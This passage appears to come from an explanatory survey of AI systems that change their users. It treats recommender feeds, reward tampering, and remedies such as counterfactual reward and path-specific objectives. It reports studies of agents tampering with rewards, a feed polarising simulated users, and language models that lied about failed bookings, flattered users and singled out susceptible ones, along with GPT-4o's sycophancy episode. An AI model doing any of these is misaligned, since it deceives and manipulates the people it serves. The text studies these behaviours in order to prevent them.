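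The right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist got recommendations that closely matched their original preferences. The same phases appeared with four types of user not in the training set: one extreme and one "anti-centrist" type on each side.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy's reward with that of two others. One recommended at random. The other was modelled on a multi-armed bandit, a method that learns which of several options gives the highest reward without considering how its choices affect later ones. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had the highest click rate so far. This bandit-style policy earned similar reward to the learned one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for that reason, because training kept producing the polarising policy when a mostly harmless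 one was nearly as good.

However, the bandit-style policy also polarises users. Ten random recommendations include on average more than three from the opposing side, and these raise later clicks just as deliberate ones would. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the learned policy's reward came from changing users. A better baseline would be the best possible score with users who never change, which for the strong-left user is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. The policy $\pi'$ from the second definition, trained on users with fixed preferences, would also be a better baseline, but it was not one of the two comparisons.

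### What a hand-built rule can prove

Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment shows that if recommendations can change users in a way that raises later clicks, a standard learning method can discover this from click counts alone and build a strategy around it, without any instruction to change users' opinions. The experiment is not evidence that feeds polarise people, or that showing people the other side's articles is a good way to polarise them, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to become polarised.

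The centrist serves as a control, because if a quirk of training had made the policy send everyone opposing articles in the second quarter, the centrist would have received them too. The feed polarised only the users on whom the rule worked. The unseen users add less evidence than they may seem to, because they followed the same rule and differed only in their starting numbers.

This setup is still far from a real platform. A feed with three sources and a fixed, immediate effect on the user is far easier to learn than one with millions of items, where any effect on a person is slow and hard to separate from everything else in their life. The field experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues involved real people but did not test what training had rewarded.

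### Changing the user or changing the reward function

AI safety researchers were already studying a similar problem, called reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by changing the reward function or the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area. Two stored numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for rocks and for diamonds. They start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds don't, and the user corrects them if the agent visits the user. But the agent can flip the numbers itself by walking over them. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

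They distinguish this from tampering with the input to the reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds over its camera, and the unaltered reward function rewards it for diamonds that aren't there.

A recommender could in principle tamper with its reward by rewriting its scoring program so that each click counted as ten, or by feeding false clicks into the counter. In the three-article feed, however, every click is real and counts as exactly 1, and only the user's likelihood of clicking changes.

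For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as "transition tampering". The user belongs to the environment, not to the rule that scores clicks, and the user's preferences help determine which state comes next. A typical reward-tampering problem also has a correct setting of the reward function that the agent's actions do not alter, such as the user's wish for diamonds, whereas a user's preferences have no such fixed setting because what the feed shows can change them.

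Everitt and colleagues draw the boundary of reward tampering differently. Their introduction mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count this influence as reward tampering that already happens today.

The disagreement is partly about where to draw a boundary. Everitt and colleagues themselves point out that a standard Markov decision process is not enough to identify reward function tampering, because someone must first decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. If the reward is based on clicks, the natural choice is the program that scores them. If it is the user's verdict, given with a thumbs-up button, it is almost as natural to choose the user's taste. Carroll and colleagues choose the user's taste, and model a person as a reward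 function that changes over time. The choice of label doesn't change what the system does, but it matters because the remedies for reward tampering protect whatever the designer has labelled as the reward function.

### Three remedies for reward tampering

*Counterfactual reward* scores the agent by the reward function that would have existed if the agent had behaved differently. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been written there if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

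In Everitt and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a safe policy and the agent predicts what the reward function would have become under it. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the numbers to favour diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. One drawback is that the agent may disregard a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

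*Uninfluenceable reward learning* is a more general requirement, for agents that learn what to aim for while they act. Armstrong and colleagues' example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, where banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the answer. Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. Leaving out some of their notation, the condition is

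$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about $\mu$, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with each $\mu$.

A weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggability, requires only that no policy can change the reward function the agent expects to end up with. An agent can still gain by influencing its goal under this condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can choose to have the two goals swapped. Whether or not it does, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward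 by losing, which is much easier.

They tested the difference with Q-learning on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the ordinary agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, it valued each career at half weight, so it took the money for a nominal reward of 4.9. By the parents' standard, it earned −0.1. A counterfactual agent, which pursued whichever career the mother would have named, fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another test, the mother would have said "banker", and the ordinary agent went to hear her answer before collecting the money. This reduced its reward by 0.4 compared with going straight to the money.

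Counterfactual reward is one way to make learning uninfluenceable. Another is for the agent to treat the user's preferences as a fixed unknown and everything the user says or does as evidence about them. According to Everitt and colleagues, such an agent may still have an incentive to make the evidence more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could include interrogating the user by force. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must decide a great deal in advance.

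*Decoupled approval* is for systems that learn from someone's approval of individual actions. Such a system usually asks for feedback on the action it takes, so if that action corrupts the feedback and receives an inflated score, training reinforces the action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) instead has the system sample a second action and ask for feedback on that one. If the system takes an action that makes all feedback highly positive, that feedback goes to whichever action the system asked about, so the corrupting action gets no special credit.

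### Why the remedies do not carry over to recommenders

The guarantees that Everitt and colleagues prove for counterfactual reward and for learning fixed preferences rest on several assumptions. The one that Kasirzadeh and Evans single out is that the reward function is "uninformative" about what happens next. In symbols, with $\Theta$ for the settings of the reward function,

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta)=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$$

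This is reasonable in the grid, where a diamond's worth does not affect how the diamonds move. But if $\Theta$ is instead the user's hidden preferences, it does affect a recommender's next state. That state includes whether the user clicked, which depends on what the user likes, as the example of Alice and Bob illustrates.

A designer can't remove this dependence without making the recommender useless. The preferences would stop affecting the next state only if clicks didn't depend on them, or if the record left out the clicks. In the second case, Kasirzadeh and Evans argue, the system could no longer connect its recommendations with their success, so reinforcement learning couldn't work.

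The assumption is false for the user's preferences, but applying the remedies to the scoring program instead does not help. In the three-article feed, a click would be worth 1 under any policy the designer might call safe, so the counterfactual reward function is identical to the real one. An agent that maximises it still shows outrage three times and still gets 2.1 clicks. Uninfluenceable learning is no better, because the feed already cannot influence the rule for scoring clicks.

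Kasirzadeh and Evans do not discuss decoupled approval, but it also fits recommenders badly. A feed learns from clicks, and users can click only on articles it displayed. A platform could instead ask people what they think of articles it did not display, but it would lose the plentiful, easily collected data that makes clicks attractive. Earlier recommendations would still have shaped the people answering, although a method that counts only immediate approval would not reward those recommendations for doing so.

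They do consider one proposal that avoids the uninformativeness assumption, scoring recommendations against a saved model of the user's preferences, but they object that the model would go out of date as people change for reasons of their own. They conclude that there is no "quick fix" to borrow. None of the remedies works here in its original form, but the counterfactual idea can be extended. Farquhar and colleagues point out that work on reward tampering often assumes that the protected part of the world cannot directly affect the rest, and they drop this assumption. Their objective scores an article by how many clicks it would have got from a user whose preferences had developed without it.

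### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot has more ways to affect people than a feed does, because it writes its own material and can fit each reply to one person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the reactions of simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

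The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, usually within a few rounds. The settings differ in whether the reward depended on changing the user:

| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned | Why ratings went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | To encourage drinking, theft or violence | The user already wanted to do it |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with the user, however extreme the view | The user already held the view |
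| Booking help | 2 | To hide a failed booking or talk the user out of it | The user believed something false or changed plans |
| Action advice | 2 | To play down the risks of, say, smoking or gambling | The user did it and enjoyed it |

In the therapy-talk and political-question settings, the model flattered users. This can be extremely dangerous, as when it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell stolen medication to pay for gambling. But each rating came right after a single reply, from a user who already wanted that answer, so neither setting rewarded the model for changing what users wanted or believed.

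Action advice comes closest to user tampering. The user is undecided, the reply affects what they do, and what they do affects their later ratings. Training greatly increased the share of users who went ahead with the harmful action. But as with the news feed, the researchers had built in the effect that rewarded this. The simulated users had a good experience after the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

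In booking help, the reward depends on what the user believes. The user cannot see that the booking tool has failed, so a false report of success earns a good rating. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip at all, a subtler form of influence that also earned good ratings.

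They call their results "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. That seems right, because a mistaken belief about a flight is a shallower change than a new set of political opinions. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level reached with one or two steps. Their experiments therefore have no counterpart to the news feed's long sequence, in which a quarter of the session consisted of articles that the user disliked.

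They do have a counterpart to its profiling phase. In one version of therapy talk, only 2 percent of users were susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to use an arbitrary cue. When the descriptions differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model used colour to tell them apart. When both groups opened with identical messages, so that the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully towards 75 percent of susceptible users and 20 percent of the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent susceptible users. Such tests average over many ordinary prompts, so they miss behaviour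 that only a few users trigger.

In therapy talk, the model identified users who already rewarded encouragement, but it did not change other users so that they rewarded it too. The experiments also involved no real users. Williams and colleagues point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people grading their answers to factual and coding questions. Those models influenced real people's beliefs, but again only for as long as it takes to grade an answer.

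The best-known case outside the laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably added to the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

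OpenAI's checks before release suggest that users found the flattery attractive. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

This is evidence that real ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, but not evidence of user tampering. Fuelling someone's anger may well change them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model earned more reward because its earlier replies had changed the people who rated the later ones. An earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is enough to produce flattery without tampering. To find tampering, OpenAI would have to check whether people became easier to please after using the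 flattering model for longer, and whether training had rewarded the earlier replies for that change.

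## Path-specific objectives: scoring an action as if it left the user unchanged

Farquhar and colleagues' method scores an article by the clicks it would get from a user it had not changed. They define the method for any part of the world that is "delicate", not only for recommenders or preferences.

### What makes a state delicate

A delicate state is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

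Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a state may be subtle. The first section covered two: there may be no ethical ranking of the state's possible values, and people may not trust the designers to describe one. The other three apply even when a designer could write a reward. First, the reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the physical machinery that computes the reward, a system that alters the machinery may also remove the punishment for altering it. Second, the reward may be illegal. A designer could easily reward a trading system for moving an asset's price, but moving the price on purpose may be market manipulation. Third, the designer may want a division of labour. If a second system relies on a measure of the first one's performance, the first should not be trying to influence the measure. Similarly, a legal system may ask judges to apply the law as it stands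 and ignore the political consequences.

For a recommender's users, the main problems are ranking and trust. The market and judge examples show that a state can be delicate even when everyone knows what a good outcome would be.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to influence it. For example, the reward in the three-article feed from the first section has no term for mood, but an ordinary optimiser still agitates the user.

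### The diagram and the arrows to cut

Farquhar and colleagues start from a Markov decision process and split the state at each step $t$ into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. The robust part holds whatever the designer is happy to let the system plan around. For instance, a platform may know exactly what price to put on the bandwidth its recommendations use, so bandwidth can go in the robust part.

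Deciding what to treat as delicate and what to treat as robust is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust, because they think a platform may fairly win loyalty through good service. A critic could reply that loyalty can become a habit that some users would rather not have.

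With $A_t$ for the action and $R_t$ for the reward, the arrows of the causal influence diagram run as follows:

- robust state, delicate state and action → next robust state
- robust state, delicate state and action → next delicate state
- action, and both parts of the state before and after it → reward
- both parts of the current state, and the latest reward → action

The reward can depend on the delicate state after the action as well as before it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, give a reason to allow for this. People usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so within one step a post can provoke an emotion in the reader and get a like because of that emotion.

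For a decision at step $t$, the path-specific objective cuts two kinds of arrow, at that step and at every later one:

$$A_{t'}\rightarrow Z_{t'+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{t'}\rightarrow Z_{t'+1}\qquad\text{for all }t'\ge t$$

The designer must cut the arrows to the user's next state from both the action and the robust state, because an action can also affect the user indirectly. Suppose a feed signs the user up for an angry newsletter. The subscription is a database record, so it belongs to the robust state, but tomorrow's newsletter will change the user's mood, and the mood will change the clicks. If the designer cut only the arrow from the action, the system could still increase its reward through the newsletter.

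The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the user's preferences still affect what they click on, and today's preferences still affect tomorrow's. The system needs these connections to recommend anything suitable.

### Effects along chosen paths

"Cutting" an arrow has an exact meaning here, taken from the study of direct and indirect effects. In a standard example, the contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along one path, roughly, as the degree to which a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted it. The pill's effect through blood chemistry is harmful, even if its total effect in some group of women is not.

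*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the formal definition. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering eliminating this side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective.

A trial that set everyone's aspirin to zero would answer a different question, because people also get headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. The right comparison gives each patient the drug, together with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without it. If $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, $Z$ is aspirin and $Y$ is recovery, the result is what Pearl calls the natural direct effect:

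$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x^*}\right]$$

The first term is a nested counterfactual of the kind in the first section. Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the *controlled* direct effect, which fixes aspirin at one chosen dose for everybody. The two can differ completely, as they do for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment. With aspirin fixed at a normal dose, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

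For larger graphs, Pearl generalises the idea to any set of paths. The analyst marks the arrows to keep, chooses a reference value $\bar a$ for the cause, and rewrites the structural function of every variable $V$ as

$$V=f^{V}\!\left(K,\;C_{\bar a},\;\varepsilon^{V}\right)$$

Here $K$ stands for the variables whose arrows into $V$ remain, and $C_{\bar a}$ for the values that the variables whose arrows into $V$ were cut would have had under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect is the ordinary total effect in this rewritten model.

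A cut arrow therefore still carries the value from the reference case. For a recommender, this means that if an election result is part of the robust state and changes the user's opinions, it still changes them in the rewritten model. Cutting the arrow removes only the effect that the system's action would have had through that arrow.

### Building the objective

Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, is a forum post that describes an early version of the objective and credits the original idea to the researcher Chris Olah. Taylor imagines an AI that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect that passes through the source code that computes the signal, so it gains nothing by rewriting that code. Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to many steps, during which the robust and delicate parts keep affecting each other.

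Their calculation for a decision at step $t$ goes like this:

1. Assume a policy $\pi$ for all later steps, namely the one the system currently expects to follow. This leaves a single open decision, so the results about single-decision diagrams apply.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$ for the present step.
3. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the system took $\bar a$ now and followed $\pi$ afterwards. Call this whole series of values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
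4. Take a candidate action $a$ and run the model again from the same starting point and with the same background noise. Wherever the delicate state enters a calculation, use the value from $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
5. Add up the reward from the second run.

Pearl's definition also subtracts the reward that the default would have earned, so the path-specific effect of $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon)\;-\;\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\bar a}(\varepsilon)$$

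The second term is the same for every candidate and cannot change their order. The agent therefore simply chooses the action with the highest expected value of the first term:

$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}\right]$$

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the instrumental control incentive by imagining two copies of the system's decision. The first affects the world only through the user, and the second affects it in every other way. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user if the first copy affects its reward. The path-specific formula sets the first copy to the default, so the system chooses only the second.

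The choice of default determines what "without it" means. A designer can imagine a harmless policy in the system's place, estimate how people tend to change by themselves, or assume the user stays as they are now. In every case, the substituted value must not depend on the action the system is choosing, or the incentive would return. The total is also hard to measure because it combines two alternative courses of one person's life. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can reveal such quantities in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

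### Why no incentive over the delicate state remains

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The proof is short.

Any directed path from the present action to a later delicate state must enter the delicate states through an arrow from an action or a robust state. The objective cuts all such arrows from step $t$ onwards. The remaining arrows into later delicate states come from earlier delicate states, and they go back to $Z_t$, whose value was set before the system acted. So no path leads from the present action to any later delicate state.

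Everitt and colleagues proved a graphical criterion under which a diagram without such a path allows no instrumental control incentive, whatever the click rates are. The cut diagram is the relevant one, even though the arrows still exist in the real world, because an agent's incentives depend on its objective. The score from step 5 equals the ordinary total reward in the model with those arrows cut, apart from the constant. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real world therefore maximises ordinary reward in the cut model and has the incentives of that model.

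The agent still has an incentive to control other things. Carey describes a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a user would give if their opinions had been shaped by inert posts instead of the posts it really showed. It keeps an instrumental control incentive on these hypothetical clicks, so it still looks for articles the user will like. Carey sums up the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable, which here is the user's opinions.

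The guarantee covers only what the designer has put in the delicate part. Suppose the designer puts a user's political opinions there but puts the list of accounts the user follows in the robust part. The feed can then score higher by changing whom the user follows, and the articles that do this best may well be the ones that change opinions. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

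Carey and colleagues also warn that if a designer rewards the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, the prediction must not itself include the effect of changing those opinions. A predictor trained on long browsing histories could learn that outrage is followed by more clicks, and its prediction for the first outrage article would then include the clicks that come from agitation. They suggest using a predictor that treats posts as independent of each other, or one trained by showing each user a single post.

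The proof also does not imply that users stay the same, because an agent can systematically change them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

### Solving the three-article example

In the three-article feed, mood is the delicate state, and the default is a neutral article at every step. The user starts calm and would stay calm under the default, so the objective scores each article by its click rate with a calm user, which is 0.5 for a neutral article and 0.3 for outrage.

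| Articles shown | Actual expected clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| neutral, neutral, neutral | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| neutral, neutral, outrage | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| neutral, outrage, outrage | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| outrage, outrage, outrage | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The best plan is now three neutral articles. The agent gives up 0.6 actual clicks, the difference between 2.1 and 1.5.

In Pearl's terms, the total effect of replacing three neutral articles with three outrage articles is a gain of 0.6 clicks. The direct effect is a loss of 0.6, because a calm user likes outrage articles less than neutral ones. The effect through mood is therefore a gain of 1.2, or 0.6 for each of the two later articles. Outrage articles get more clicks only because they change the user's mood, and the path-specific score leaves out that effect.

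The table scores whole plans, but the definition scores one action at a time and takes later behaviour as given. If the system expects to show outrage at the second and third steps, only the first article in the default run is neutral, and the user's moods are calm, calm and agitated. With those moods, a neutral first article scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.7 and an outrage article scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5. If the system expects to show neutral articles later, the scores are 1.5 and 1.3. The neutral article wins by 0.2 either way, because the later moods are the same for both candidates. The same comparison applies at the second and third steps, so the system never shows the outrage articles it expected to show.

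In this example a one-step optimiser would also show three neutral articles. The two methods choose differently when an action leads to more clicks later through the robust state. Suppose the feed can use a slot to ask which language the user prefers to read. The question gets no click and doesn't affect mood, but afterwards a calm user clicks on neutral articles at a rate of 0.8. Asking first gives 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 clicks, compared with 1.5 for three neutral articles. The language setting is part of the robust state, so the path-specific agent counts the later clicks and asks the question. A one-step optimiser never asks, because it compares only the immediate clicks, which are 0 for the question and 0.5 for a neutral article.

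### Adapting to changes from elsewhere

Now suppose the user arrives agitated after an argument with a colleague, and the system can tell. The default run starts from the user's real mood. In this example nothing calms an agitated user, so the user would have stayed agitated even with neutral articles. Outrage therefore scores 0.9 and a neutral article 0.2, and the agent shows outrage three times for 2.7 expected clicks. If the argument happens between the first and second articles, the agent shows one neutral article and then outrage twice, for 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3 expected clicks.

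The difference between Pearl's natural and controlled effects matters in practice here. A system scored as though every user were always calm, like a drug trial with the aspirin set to zero, would keep showing neutral articles to the agitated user. Each article would be scored at 0.5 clicks but would actually get 0.2.

The path-specific objective leaves the reward for clicks unchanged, so a feed can still serve outrage to somebody who is already upset. Many people would fairly object to this, but their objection is to the reward for clicks.

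### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate both the restraint and the adaptation with a small simulated world. An agent's goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
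| Take the long path | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent in this example uses the simplest default, that the person stays where they are now. It can still barge, but its score is calculated as if the person remained on the path and the short path still led nowhere, so barging and then taking the short path scores 0. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

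Another experiment used an agent that has a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. After that, the person's current position is the river, and the agent takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three agents using a second measure, which they call an oracle. It is the same reward with 11 subtracted for barging. The path-specific agents never received this measure in training.

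| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no mistakes | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random mistakes | long path, or short path after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

If an accident has already put the person in the river, an agent that still took the long path would do worse on the second measure, because the ice cream would melt and the person would still be in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think that people often want an agent to be flexible enough to switch to the short path in this case. This flexibility looks less attractive given that the agent does not help the person out of the river. It has no incentive to help because the reward includes nothing for a rescue, and removing a different incentive does not change that.

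The example has three actions and a person with two possible positions, so the result follows directly from the payoffs. It shows the mechanism but is not evidence of how the method performs with human users. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would solve this problem, but they intend their method for states where nobody knows what penalty to write.

### Why a lower reward is the intended result

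The path-specific agent earns a reward of 1 where the ordinary agent earns 10, and the path-specific feed gets 1.5 clicks where the ordinary feed gets 2.1. These lower scores are expected, though in most of machine learning they would be failures. The designer accepted from the start that the reward leaves out something important, what happens to the user. The ordinary agent earned some of its reward by exploiting that omission, so an agent that stops exploiting it must lose that part.

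If agitating people makes them click more, a platform that tests two feeds and keeps the one with more clicks will keep the feed that agitates people. The same thing can happen less visibly if a company trains every version of its feed on a path-specific objective but chooses among the versions by actual clicks. Versions that change users in ways that increase clicks will tend to survive, so selection will restore the incentive that training removed. Farquhar and colleagues ran a recommender simulation that repeatedly copies the best-scoring systems and discards the worst, and they used the path-specific score to choose which systems to copy.

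The clumsy agent in the ice-cream example shows the same problem on a small scale. Its accidents raised its ordinary reward from 1 to 1.43, so an engineer who adjusted the error rate to get more reward would make the agent clumsier.

A low reward doesn't prove that the objective is working, because a feed that recommends badly also gets few clicks. To find out, a designer has to compare the system's path-specific score with those of other policies and separately check what has happened to the users.

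### Not aiming to change someone, and not changing them

A path-specific objective amounts to the instruction "do not aim to change the user". The user may still change a great deal, because the calculation holds their state at its default only for scoring, while the actual user reads the articles. The instruction therefore differs from "do not change the user" and "keep the user as they are", though the default state used in scoring makes them easy to confuse.

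Two cases show how the instructions differ. In the first, the user is calm but already prefers outrage articles, clicking on them at a rate of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for neutral articles. Outrage articles will still agitate them. In the second, the user is agitated, and a friend has sent a message that would calm the user down. The feed can deliver the message or hide it.

| Instruction | Outrage that a calm user prefers | A friend's calming message |
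|---|---|---|
| Do not aim to change the user | shows it | gains nothing by hiding it |
| Do not change the user | withholds it | delivers it |
| Keep the user as they are | withholds it | hides it |

The path-specific feed shows the outrage articles because each scores 0.6 with a calm user, and the agitation they cause does not affect their scores. A rule against changing the user forbids showing them, regardless of why the feed selects them.

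An ordinary click-maximiser would do harm by hiding the friend's message, because it can get 2.7 clicks by showing three outrage articles to an agitated user but at most 2.1 from a calmed one. Suppose the path-specific feed's default is to deliver the message and then show neutral articles. Its calculation then assumes a calm user whether or not the real message gets through, so its best score is 1.5 either way and it gains nothing by hiding the message. A rule against changing the user also protects the message if change is measured from the state the user would otherwise have reached. If the rule is instead to keep users as they are, the feed has a reason to hide the message, because delivering it would calm them.

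A common proposal for stopping a system from changing its users is an impact measure, which penalises the system according to how far the user ends up from some baseline. Ward and colleagues observe that this penalty gives the system a new incentive to control the user's preferences, since it gains by holding them close to the baseline. The system might, for example, stop someone from developing a new interest. They point out that a path-specific objective gives the system no reason either to change the user's preferences or to stop new interests from developing.

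This protection is weak, however, because hiding the friend's message does not by itself raise or lower the path-specific feed's score. If hiding the message freed a little space on the screen for an article that would bring another 0.01 clicks, the feed would hide it.

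## Choosing what the user would have been like otherwise

In the three-article feed, the default was a neutral article at every step, which left a calm user calm. Real platforms have no obvious default, and the choice can determine which articles the objective favours. The default state must be independent of the action the system is choosing. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it must also be independent of the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that training converges assume a score that does not shift as the policy changes.

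### Freezing the user

The simplest default is that the user stays as they are. Everitt and colleagues propose that the platform train a separate model to predict which posts the user would click on, then reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this a frozen preference model. Changing the user has no effect on the model, so the recommender gets no extra reward for doing so.

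Freezing requires little knowledge because the designer doesn't have to forecast how the user would change. The designer needs only a record of the user at one moment and an estimate of how that user would respond to each post. Farquhar and colleagues recommend freezing only where they expect the user to change relatively little.

A frozen model of a user becomes inaccurate when the user changes for reasons unrelated to the platform. Suppose the platform froze its model of a man before his daughter was born, when he clicked on 40% of the football articles he was shown and 5% of the articles about babies. He now clicks on 70% of the baby articles, but the recommender still uses the 5% figure and keeps showing him football.

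### Forecasting a user the system did not influence

A designer can instead estimate how the user would have changed anyway, for example by writing a rule for how preferences drift. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues tried a rule in which each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. To write such a rule for real people, a designer has to know how their preferences usually drift, but the available data may come from people who were using a recommender all along. The rule would then include the usual effects of recommenders. If those effects include agitation, the system would still gain nothing by agitating a particular user, but it might serve a calm user as if they were already agitated.

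Farquhar and colleagues consider it more principled to pick a policy the designer trusts, simulate how the user would develop under it, and use the resulting states. This requires a model of how people respond to content they never saw. The simulation may also have no single answer, because a person's life over several years is at least as unpredictable as the simulated world that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduces for testing side effects. Chance and small differences lead to very different outcomes in that world, so its default is a distribution of states, which the designers estimate by running the simulation many times.

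The designer also has to justify trusting the policy. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing, an obvious candidate, is not always safe. For example, a local news feed that shows nothing during a flood leaves its users worse informed.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) distinguish a system that nobody switched on from one that is running but always takes an action with no effect. If nobody had switched on a feed, the user might read something else, whereas a feed that was running but had no effect might leave them with a blank page.

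Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty choosing a neutral comparison. Carroll and colleagues list several that these researchers have used: a chronological feed (possibly the most common), another recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Comparing with no platform requires knowing what people do when they leave, and some will go to a rival platform.

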